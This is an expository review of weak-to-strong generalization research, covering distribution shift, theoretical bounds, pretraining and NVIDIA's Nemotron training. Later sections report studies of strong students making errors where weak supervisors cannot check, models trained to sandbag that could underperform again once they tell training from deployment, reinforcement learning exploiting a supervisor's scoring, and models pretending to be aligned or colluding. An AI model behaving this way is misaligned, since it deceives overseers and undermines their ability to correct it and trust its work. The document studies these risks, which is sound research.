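In the standard experiment, the teacher labels the same kind of data it was trained on. Jeon et al. tested what happens under distribution shift, when the teacher labels a different kind. They first repeated OpenAI's image experiment and got a similar result. The AlexNet teacher scored 54.9%, the DINO student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, for a PGR of about 60%. When AlexNet labeled distorted images instead, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion tested.

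Natural shifts were nearly as damaging. These were wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from different times. On average across the three, the teacher scored 45.6% and the student 46.8%, with a ceiling above 80%, and PGR was 1.8%.

The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers, and the student learns during training how much weight to give each. With three teachers, it raised average accuracy to 51.5% and PGR to 16%. On the wildlife photographs, RAVEN's accuracy was six points higher than plain training's, but its PGR was only 12 points higher because the gap was so wide. On AnthropicHH, where the gap was narrower, debate raised PGR by 35 points with an accuracy gain of 0.7 points.

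Results held up better on text. On Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, plain training recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap, depending on the pair of models. But the shifted tests had more training data than the unshifted ones, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the shift. One of the medical tests is hardly informative because the teacher scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%. With so small a gap, eight methods whose accuracies differed by at most 1.8 points had PGRs ranging from −53% to 43%.

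Jeon et al. also took the step that OpenAI had left out of its reward-modeling test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant on a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher's preferences and had GPT-4o judge the assistant's responses. On harmlessness data with no distribution shift, the win rate was 59.8% for the teacher and 61.5% for the student, against a ceiling of 67.0%. The student's PGR was therefore 23%, which RAVEN raised to 53%. In two tests with a distribution shift, plain training recovered 22% and 41% of the gap. OpenAI's figure for reward modeling was about 10%. The measures differ and the models are small, but these results are a reason not to treat OpenAI's poor result on preference data as final.

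A narrower mismatch between the teacher's and student's data can also reduce the gains. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier may learn to rely on grass and then fail to recognize a cow in the desert. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, and the desert cows are the minority group. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, varied the share of minority examples in the teacher's data and in the student's data across four image datasets. The student's gain tended to shrink as the two shares moved apart. In one case from their theory, minority examples make up 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's. If the groups are distinct enough, the student then can't outperform its teacher, however much data it gets.

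If the teacher learned from skewed data, giving the student balanced data makes the gain smaller, even though balancing is the obvious way to correct the skew. Presumably the teacher gets many minority examples wrong, and a balanced dataset contains more of them.

Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and type of mismatch. The average relative improvement was about 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. No other method here has been so consistent over so many trials, but every trial involved image classification and the mismatch that the method was designed to fix.

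### Seeds, accuracies and the missing baseline

Most of these papers report accuracies beside PGR, so readers can spot an inflated percentage. They are less consistent about repeating runs. Training the same model with different random seeds gives slightly different scores, so it is hard to tell a small improvement from luck without several runs. Jeon et al. averaged ten runs for images and three for text. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* used ten random starting points, *EnsemW2S* (2024) gives averages and standard errors over three runs, and *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) includes error bars for its PGRs, such as 0.218 ± 0.022 for one teacher. The main tables in the debate and selective papers give one figure per result, without error bars, even where the differences are under a point.

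Prompting had rivaled finetuning for OpenAI's largest models, so a fair test of a new training method would include the strong model with a good prompt and no finetuning. The main comparisons in the papers on debate, selective weak-to-strong generalization, multiple capabilities, overfitting and distribution shift all lack this baseline. They show that a new method beats plain finetuning on weak labels, but not that finetuning was needed.

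### How far the two criticisms hold

Later studies reproduced the effect in language models from several developers, in image classifiers and in assistants trained on preferences, with students of up to 72 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues found that it emerges only after a model has had enough pretraining. It can also vanish when the teacher labels unfamiliar data. Students recovered anywhere from almost none of the performance gap, on school mathematics, to more than half of it, on familiar images.

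The complaint about improvements is much better supported. The confidence loss helped on SciQ but hurt performance on BoolQ with the same two models. Methods that select or clean the labels have done better, but mostly in tests by their own inventors, and none of these studies shows one method working best on yes-or-no questions, written reasoning and human preferences alike. Even in Anthropic's 2026 project, the human-tuned baseline had a PGR of just 0.23. EleutherAI concluded in 2024 that because results vary so much between tasks, someone has to check how a student has generalized, using a more reliable signal than the weak labels. A developer with such a signal for every new task would have much less need for a weak teacher.

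## Why can a student beat its teacher, and can the gain be predicted?

Uneven results would matter less if developers could predict which teachers and tasks will produce a gain. Predicting this requires a theory of why a student can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

Suppose a small teacher model classifies film reviews mostly by counting positive words, so it labels "hardly the masterpiece I was promised" as favorable. A large student model trained on those labels could also learn to count words. But pretraining has probably already given it a representation of whether a reviewer liked a film, and a simple rule based on that representation agrees with most of the labels. Matching the wrong labels too would take a more complicated rule. If the student learns the simple rule, it is right more often than its teacher. If it can represent the word count just as easily, training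 doesn't favor the true concept, and the student learns the teacher's mistakes.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur turned this intuition into a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They define a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its teacher's. The theorem is:

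student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the misfit, which is how much the two disagree. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12 (invented numbers), the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof assumes nothing about how the teacher goes wrong, but it does need four other assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and training minimizes squared error.
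- Finetuning leaves the student's representations fixed and picks a function of them from a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The linear functions of the representations form such a set.
- The true function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher over all possible inputs, not just a sample.

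The theorem follows from treating each possible function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The truth lies inside the set of functions available to the student, and the teacher usually lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the set nearest the teacher. In the triangle joining student, teacher and truth, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. Otherwise a small step toward the truth, which stays inside the set, would bring the student closer to the teacher. The square of the side opposite that angle is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit between student and teacher.

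The bound gains extra error terms when the sample is finite or the truth lies slightly outside the set, and these terms can be large in practice. Charikar and colleagues tested eight small teachers on a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight cases, the student's error was higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit (1.07 against 0.90 for the best student). On other molecular data, the teacher's error minus the misfit was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

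The same quantity worked better for ranking teachers. On two of the three molecular datasets, the teacher with the smallest difference between error and misfit produced the best student. On the third, choosing the teacher this way gave a student with an error of about 5.0, while the best student had an error of 3.8.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju have since extended the theorem to cross-entropy, and therefore to classification, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They also proved a similar result for weighted averages of several strong models when the student's set isn't convex, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

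### When the student can copy its teacher exactly

If the student can reproduce its teacher perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain. The transfer-learning account of Somerstep and colleagues covers a case like this. It rests on the same mixture of concepts as their work on label refinement, where a concept might be a persona. The weak teacher has the right concept but lacks the strong model's abilities. In their example, the teacher was Falcon-7B, which answered questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it got the style right but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

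Their theorem gives a lower limit on the student's error after naive finetuning. The limit is at least

(1 / (1 + η))² × B_teacher + (η / (1 + η))² × B_original

where B_teacher and B_original are the squared biases (systematic errors) of the teacher and of the strong model before finetuning, and η measures how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. With η at zero, the student inherits the teacher's whole bias. With η at 1 and both squared biases at 0.4, the limit is 0.2, so the student may beat its teacher but can't reach the truth. Mixing two biased models doesn't remove the bias.

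This result is consistent with the misfit bound. In the transfer-learning model, the teacher and student are both linear functions of the same inputs, so the student can copy the teacher, and the misfit bound doesn't guarantee any gain either.

Somerstep and colleagues proposed refinement as a solution. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo read some weakly labeled examples, then named Paul Newman in its answer while still talking like a pirate. The researchers proved that the influence of wrong concepts falls exponentially as the number of examples grows, assuming the teacher's errors never resemble one of those concepts. Their later, more pessimistic paper on refinement considers what happens when the errors do resemble one.

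They also objected to measuring success against the teacher. They count weak-to-strong generalization as having occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. By that standard, naive finetuning often failed in their mathematics tests, leaving GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate than before. The misfit bound can't rule out such a drop, because it compares the student only with its teacher.

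### Stopping early

A student that could copy its teacher may still outperform it if training stops early enough. Oliveira and Paquette analyzed this in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. In a random feature network, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the output layer is trained. Their teacher has a limited number of neurons and their student has infinitely many, so with enough training the student could match the teacher everywhere.

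The student learns simple patterns first and intricate ones much later. When the truth is a simple pattern, stopping training at the right time leaves a student that has learned the truth but has barely begun to learn the teacher's more intricate errors. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. When the truth has a single level of complexity, stopping at the right time gives an improvement of that order. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error rises back to the teacher's.

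The right stopping time depends on how complex the truth is, which the developer may not know. If the truth mixes simple and intricate patterns, no single stopping time may suit both, and the gain may be smaller. OpenAI had the same difficulty with reward modeling, where it needed ground-truth labels to find the best stopping point.

A student that matches its training labels exactly can still beat its teacher. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) constructs a case where the weak labels get closer to random guesses as the problem grows. The student can fit these labels perfectly and still get new examples right, because a faint signal adds up over a very large number of labels.

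### Different features, different mistakes

None of this explains why a student beats a teacher that was already capable of the task. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, attribute the gain to differences between the features the two models use. For example, one model might identify a car's make from the logo and another from the shape of the body, and either would be enough. A teacher that learned body shapes from a few badly labeled photographs will make mistakes, but they will have little to do with logos. For a student that uses logos, these mistakes are random noise, which averages out over many examples.

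The formula uses intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent features a model needs for the task. Let d_w be this number for the teacher, d_s for the student, and d_sw a measure of the overlap between their features. The teacher trains on n correct but noisy labels and the student on N weak ones. The part of the error caused by label noise is then proportional to:

- teacher: d_w / n
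- student: d_sw / n + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_sw) / n

In an invented example with d_w = 100, d_s = 20, d_sw = 10, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the teacher's figure is 0.100. The student's is 0.010 + 0.002 × 0.090, or about 0.0102, roughly a tenth as much. Almost all of the student's figure comes from the shared features, and adding more weak labels won't reduce that part.

This account supports choosing a teacher that is both accurate and different from the student. But it covers only errors caused by noise in the teacher's own training labels. Dong and colleagues assume that both models have features good enough for the task, so the formula doesn't apply to a teacher that makes systematic errors because its features are inadequate.

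### Two 2026 papers on what pretraining contributes

The accounts so far mostly take the student's representations as given. In May 2026, Yao and colleagues asked how pretraining makes them good enough. In the model they study, the correct answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. They represent pretraining with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the one that determines the correct answer, the student starts finetuning with a large advantage.

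A student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the student starts close enough to the truth, training pulls it closer despite the teacher's errors. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the student's squared distance from the truth. This bound is a weighted average of its initial value and a floor, and the weight shifts to the floor as training continues. The floor is higher when the teacher is more biased or the training steps are larger.

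The proof guarantees only a small region around the true direction, extending from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on which of the three calculated activation functions is used. In simulations, the region extended to about 50 degrees. The theorem also limits the student's distance from the truth, but it doesn't give a formula for how much the student outperforms the teacher.

Yao and colleagues then tested real language models. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with 1-billion-parameter teachers from the same families, and trained them to predict which responses people or AI raters preferred for helpfulness and harmlessness. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their teachers. Student performance improved with later checkpoints and then leveled off.

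Success also correlated with how accurately a linear classifier could detect the relevant concept from the pretrained model's representations, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This accuracy predicted success better than the pretraining loss did. Some of the correlation is expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of the frozen models. Measuring the classifier's accuracy also requires correct labels.

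*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student whose features change during training. The reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on one direction. The student is a two-layer network, and pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a subspace with s dimensions without identifying the direction itself. A small teacher specializes in one task. The main theorem shows that the student finds that task's direction after about s^1.5 training examples, regardless of the input's dimension. A second result shows that the student retains what it learned about the other tasks.

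This supports OpenAI's idea that weak labels elicit knowledge the student already has. Anthropic's internal coherence maximization takes that idea further by doing without a teacher's labels. However, the theorem doesn't prove that the student beats its teacher on the task being taught. Under the theorem, the student finds the direction only about as accurately as the teacher's errors permit. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it also retains its other abilities, which the specialist teacher never had.

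They also found that standard finetuning on correct labels makes the student forget related tasks, but this procedure differs from weak-to-strong training in more than its labels. Weak-to-strong training uses inputs concentrated on the relevant task and applies a mathematical transformation to the teacher's scores. The experiments used only synthetic data, and the theory does not cover training the network's output layer, so it does not extend to a working reward model.

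### Predicting the gain without correct labels

Xue et al. come closest to predicting the gain in advance. They compare the main features in the two models' representations and measure how much the student covers that the teacher doesn't. The student can reproduce the teacher's errors in the part that only the student covers, so a smaller value should mean a better result. Computing this measure takes no task labels, and it correlated strongly with students' performance across eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 language models. A developer could use it to compare pairs of models before training any students. It predicts a trend, but not how many points a given student will gain or whether it will gain at all.

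In general, unlabeled data can't settle that last question. Li and Cai proved this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* with two imaginary worlds that have the same inputs, teacher, weak labels and trained student. Only the truth differs:

| | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 |
| World B | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 |

In both worlds, the student drops a part of the teacher's labels that it can't represent. This makes the student less accurate in World A, where that part was correct, and more accurate in World B, where it was wrong. A developer can't work out which world they are in from unlabeled data, however much they have.

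The misfit bound avoids the problem by assuming that the student can represent the truth. Under that assumption, a developer can measure the misfit, or how much the student disagrees with its teacher, after training and calculate a minimum gain without any correct labels. If the assumption is wrong, the misfit may instead reflect a loss in accuracy. Charikar and colleagues saw this in a simulation where the larger network had too little pretraining data and learned worse representations than the smaller one. The student's loss in accuracy was about equal to the misfit.

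The assumption doesn't have to hold perfectly. For linear students, Li and Cai's formulas imply that a gain is certain if the error the student would have after training on correct labels (the strong ceiling) is less than a quarter of the misfit. In the example with a misfit of 0.12, that error would have to be below 0.03. But measuring it requires correct labels, so for a task that nobody can check, the developer would have to assume that the error is small enough.

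A modest number of correct labels may be enough to decide whether training would help. In Li and Cai's simulations, this took about 100 to 110 labels when all the candidate comparisons were duplicates of each other. When the comparisons were independent, it took 175 labels for two candidates and 749 for 256. These figures allow a 10% chance of getting at least one decision wrong. They come from artificial data, and small gains or noisy labels would require more labels.

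Burns and colleagues froze their models, trained only a linear classifier on top, and saw trends similar to those from full finetuning. This offers some reassurance that theories about linear students apply to language models. A developer could also use this method as a small, quick trial to measure the misfit before a full run. Together with a few hundred correct labels, such a trial would probably be more informative than any of the formulas.

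### Reward modeling and reinforcement learning

Existing theory partly covers reward modeling. Awano and Suzuki analyze learning a reward directly, and Yao and colleagues ran their checkpoint experiments on preference data. Reward models usually learn from comparisons with a cross-entropy loss, and the extended misfit theorem applies to that loss.

None of these papers analyzes the next stage, in which reinforcement learning trains an assistant against the finished reward model. The misfit bound would not automatically apply there, because it limits the average error on a fixed distribution of inputs, and reinforcement learning changes that distribution by making the assistant produce more of whatever scores well. Suppose a reward model is accurate on 999 responses in 1,000 and greatly overrates the other one. Its average error may be small, but training can push the assistant toward responses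 like that one.

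## Do these experiments resemble people supervising more capable AI?

Even a theory that predicted every gain in these experiments might not apply to human supervisors. The experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, and people can check the student's answers. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons this setup could make their results too optimistic. Today's students may be unusually bad at copying their teachers' mistakes, and their pretraining data may have included the tested tasks. Other researchers have worried that teacher and student share mistakes, that a capable student could mislead its teacher, and that real supervisors would have no correct answers to check against. Later experiments partly address the concerns about pretraining and shared mistakes, but replies to the other three still depend mostly on assumptions.

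In one respect, the experiments were harder than the problem they model, because the gap between supervisor and student could be larger. The OpenAI team wanted to align the first model able to automate alignment research, and assumed it would be only moderately superhuman, with a gap of, for example, at most four orders of magnitude in effective compute. Their experiments covered gaps of up to seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

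### Would a stronger AI copy human errors?

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human writing as current models do. When such a model trains on human labels, it could learn to predict what a person would answer rather than the correct answer. Those predictions would fit the labels better than correct answers would, because they would also match the labels that people got wrong. The model would then perform at a human level despite being capable of more.

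The GPT-4 models had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. Students in many cases agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they did copy some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. That trend would be encouraging if it also held for human teachers, but it may only mean that a small model's errors are unfamiliar to a large one.

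Burns and colleagues tested what happens when copying is easy. They put the teacher's answer in every prompt and asked for the student's own, so the student could match every label by repeating the teacher's answer. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning. With the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real gains. The test is harsher than human supervision would be, because the student would have to predict a human's verdict instead of reading it in the prompt. Still, almost all of the gain disappeared even though the student's knowledge and the accuracy of the labels had not changed.

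The type of error in the labels also affects how much the student improves on its teacher. In a simpler experiment on science questions, the researchers trained classifiers on one model's internal representations and let the teacher use only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's answers, and it was barely more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student corrected for the random flips but was only about as accurate as the limited teacher. Human labels presumably contain both kinds. Training on many labels can average out slips of attention, but the student can learn a misconception that most raters share because it is a consistent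 pattern.

People also make more mistakes on hard cases. To study this, the OpenAI team finetuned models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on human players' attempts. The models improved on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones, rated 2000 or above, they did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often performed well.

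Later work on related methods gives little reason to dismiss the concern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that train without labels or with labels for easy examples only, rather than on a weak teacher's labels. Some of its datasets contain a feature that competes with truth in the model's representations or is more prominent than it. All the prompting and probing methods did worse on these datasets, and combining several predictors helped with only some of the features. "What people would say" could plausibly be such a feature in a future model.

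### Had the students already seen the tasks?

Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text included simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their datasets. If so, the student had read competent human answers to the kind of question on which it later outperformed its teacher. A superhuman model may instead acquire its most valuable knowledge through, for example, reinforcement learning. In that case, no human text would show that knowledge in use, and it might be harder to bring out through training. The researchers suspected that seeing similar questions in pretraining helps prompting more than finetuning, which would make their strong prompting results an especially poor guide to future models.

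The image experiment avoids the problem because the DINO models never saw a category label during pretraining. The researchers froze them, trained a simple classifier on top with AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested it on 10,000 others. The larger student had a PGR of 41.5%, and a smaller one scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. Jeon et al. later got a similar result with the same kind of teacher and student. A student can therefore outperform its teacher on a task it never saw anyone perform during pretraining.

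This is only a partial answer, because sorting photographs into categories that people defined is very different from judging code or research that people can't understand. The image models also had plenty of relevant material to learn from, even without labels.

The checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues is harder to interpret. Language models outperformed their teachers only after enough pretraining. This could be because students need good general representations of helpfulness and harm, or because they need to have read text resembling the test. The study did not separate the two explanations. Its simulations suggest that pretraining has to supply the relevant concept in some form, though the data may not need to include answers. The researchers left mathematical reasoning and code for future work.

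A better test would use human teachers and an ability that people lack. One experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes close. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to guess which the man wrote. Pretrained models are far better at this than people. Five annotators labeled 100 examples to measure human accuracy and were right about 60% of the time. They also labeled 48 examples for use in a prompt, with 53.8% accuracy. Prompting with those 48 labels did not bring out the models' full ability, and neither did the commercial training that turns base models into assistants.

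This result is weak evidence against human supervision, because labels that are right 53.8% of the time give very little information about the task. The models could have failed even if they copied no one's errors and their knowledge was not unusually hard to elicit. Prompting with 48 labels is also very different from finetuning on thousands. An experiment that Burns and colleagues had suggested would be more informative. In it, third-grade children would supervise the strongest available models, and researchers would check whether the results resemble those with small models as teachers.

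### Do teacher and student make the same mistakes?

If a teacher and student get the same questions wrong, neither can correct the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this affects learning from weak labels. Their similarity score is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

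Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same answer. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models had the same accuracies but unrelated errors. For two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If they actually agree on 84% of the questions, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance.

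The experiment paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between each finetuned teacher and the untrained student, then trained the student with the confidence loss. These are the average accuracies over all 180 runs:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
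| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the teacher knows | 89.2% |

Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation arises because a student has more to gain when its teacher starts out well ahead. Controlling for the initial accuracy gap reduces the correlation to −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. Calculating similarity also requires knowing the correct answers, because the expected agreement depends on each model's accuracy.

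Goel and colleagues then looked at individual questions. Where the teacher was wrong but the ceiling model was right, the trained student answered correctly 71.9% of the time, which supports the idea that training elicits knowledge the student already has. Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was correct 42.2% of the time. The researchers attributed these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some may be luck, because two training runs of the same model rarely produce identical mistakes. But if the researchers are mostly right, the standard ceiling is too low, and weak labels add to the student's knowledge as well as eliciting it.

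Human supervisors may have an advantage over model supervisors, because people and language models probably differ more than two language models do, so a person could supply knowledge that the student lacks. But a student trained on human text may also have learned common human misconceptions. The study did not measure how similar people and models are, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

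The results are more directly relevant to plans that use AI systems as supervisors, including bootstrapping. Across 130 language models, the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

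AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). If this continues as models improve, a chain of AI supervisors could pass along errors that none of them can detect. The evidence is correlational and relies on multiple-choice tests to measure similarity. To establish a cause, someone would have to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

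### Could a student mislead its teacher?

The OpenAI plan assumed that base models would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so would not pretend to be aligned. Burns and colleagues said this assumption still needed testing. If it is wrong, a student might behave well where its supervisor can check and badly elsewhere.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* looked for a pattern like this in models trained to prefer harmless responses. The researchers trained one student on weak harmlessness labels alone and another on the same labels plus a conflicting goal. In one version, the conflicting goal directly rewarded the student for making harmful predictions. In a more realistic version, it came from 4,000 examples that favored helpful responses. The researchers then collected the cases that the first student got right and the second got wrong.

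The deception score is the share of these new errors that occur in cases where the strong student "knows" the answer and the weak teacher does not. A model counted as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, its confidence in that answer was at least 75%. Nearly all the scores in the reward-modeling tests were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable teachers. The pattern also appeared when the student saw only which response the teacher preferred, without the teacher's confidence. Putting an intermediate model between teacher and student reduced the scores but did not eliminate the problem.

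The experiments show where errors accumulate, which is a concern for a supervisor who can't see them, but they don't show that the student intended to deceive anyone. Where the teacher lacks knowledge, its labels are uncertain or wrong, so they do little to counter a conflicting goal. New errors would concentrate there even if the student had no representation of its teacher. The researchers argued against a purely mechanical explanation because the deception score grew faster than the area of knowledge that only the student had. They also found that training only on the teacher's correct, confident labels did not help. But that training set leaves out most of the cases the teacher doesn't understand, so it also does little to counter the conflicting goal there. For students trained without a conflicting goal, the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't separate deception from the effect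 of wrong labels.

In a later paper, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, researchers ensured the unwanted behavior was present by training models to do worse than they could on mathematics, science and programming tasks. They then tried to restore the models' performance using weaker supervisors. Finetuning on the supervisor's demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning worked reliably. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's scoring instead of solving the problems. Finetuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

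The success depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could tell, it could perform well in training and underperform again afterward. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted two other limits: the tasks were short and single-step, and artificially trained underperformance may be more superficial than behavior a model develops by itself. The study is therefore decent evidence that weak supervision can undo one kind of strategic behavior when the model can't distinguish training from deployment, a condition developers may struggle to guarantee.

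If that condition fails, other common methods may not be much of a backup. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. They judged reinforcement learning from human feedback vulnerable to five, including a model that pretends to be aligned early in training. They judged weak-to-strong training vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion between AI systems. They allowed that good enough feedback might prevent deception from developing. Their analysis, which they described as exploratory, is based on reasoning about how the techniques work and includes no new experiments.

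### Who checks the student without an answer key?

Researchers in these experiments use correct labels to train the weak teacher, choose between methods, and calculate PGR. People supervising a superhuman model would not have those labels.

Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 and about half the language datasets out of development to guard against choosing a method that happened to suit a few familiar datasets. But the held-out datasets were also yes-or-no questions with known answers, so they can't show whether a method chosen on tasks people can check would work on tasks they can't.

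The researchers' results give a rough idea of how much correct labels help. On the language tasks, using correct labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using weak labels to decide. Better methods can reduce this dependence. When the gap between teacher and student was large, correct labels improved on weak ones by about 15 points with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

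EleutherAI raised a broader objection, arguing that people supervising superhuman models would need a more reliable signal than the weak labels. It would be the equivalent of a validation set, the examples that machine learning researchers keep out of training and use to check a model before relying on it. Even a student that has generalized as intended needs this check, so weak-to-strong generalization can't be a complete solution to scalable oversight.

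One reply is that supervisors may need only a few reliable labels. In many cases, Li and Cai's simulations needed at most a few hundred, and a panel of experts with AI assistance and plenty of time might be able to produce that many. This would help with tasks that are slow or expensive to judge, but not with tasks that nobody can judge. For those, developers would have to validate a method on easier tasks and assume it also works on the harder ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* warns against trusting benchmarks this way, since "failures could happen silently" without correct labels.

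Burns and colleagues also proposed looking for signs of good generalization that require no answer key, such as whether a student's answers are consistent with one another. A student whose answers conflict must be wrong somewhere, so this check can expose some failures, but passing it doesn't show that the answers are right. The human labels in the blog-post experiment were perfectly consistent, yet about 40% of them were wrong on the test examples.

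## Has any laboratory trained a released model this way?

Developers can use a weak teacher in a product without settling these doubts, because people can still check most of what an assistant does. Whether anyone has done so depends on what counts as use. It helps to separate three levels:

- Level 1: Output from a weaker model helps train a stronger model that the developer releases.
- Level 2: The recipe also includes a method for taking the student beyond its weaker teacher, as the confidence loss was meant to do.
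- Level 3: The developer uses such a method to supervise work that people cannot judge.

NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a nonprofit), Alibaba and OpenAI have published accounts of training that bear on the question. NVIDIA, Ai2 and Alibaba have reached level 1. Ai2 came close to level 2, and none of these accounts describes level 3.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA released its Nemotron-4 340B models in June 2024, six months after the OpenAI paper. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a stage called "Iterative Weak-to-Strong Alignment" and credits Burns and colleagues with the inspiration. NVIDIA needed many example conversations to turn its base model into an assistant. Collecting them from people is slow and expensive, so NVIDIA had other models write them. It then had to choose which model should write them and find out whether a weak writer would limit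 the new model.

NVIDIA called a model weak or strong according to its test results, regardless of size. The process ran alongside pretraining:

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, wrote dialogues and pairs of better and worse responses. NVIDIA chose it because it was strong and had a permissive license.
2. NVIDIA trained an unfinished version of its own 340-billion-parameter base model on this data. The resulting assistant outperformed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.
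3. That assistant replaced Mixtral as the writer. Its data was better, and NVIDIA used it to train a later version of the base model.

After several rounds of generating and refining data, NVIDIA concluded that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model".

This comes close to the near-term benefit that Burns and colleagues had hoped for, but NVIDIA didn't rely on weak supervision alone. It also used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for finetuning and half to train a reward model and tune the assistant's preferences. Models generated more than 98% of the data for finetuning and preference training, but the human ratings had a wide influence through the reward model. NVIDIA used it to filter out synthetic dialogues that scored below a threshold and, in later rounds, to choose which of two responses the assistant should prefer. A general language model had made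 those choices at first, but it was right on only 54% of a set of hard comparisons, barely better than guessing, while the reward model was right on 87%.

NVIDIA built the reward model on the same 340-billion-parameter base model that the company was training, so the reward model was not a weak teacher either. For mathematics problems with known answers, and for instructions such as "answer in three paragraphs", NVIDIA used reference answers or a program to determine which response was correct.

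These other sources of supervision probably mattered a lot. The last three rounds of preference training, which relied mostly on the reward model's scores, raised accuracy on a test of following exact instructions from 61.7% to 79.9%. NVIDIA attributed the improvement across its weak-to-strong rounds to better base models and better data. It did not report a strong ceiling, so nobody can calculate Nemotron's PGR.

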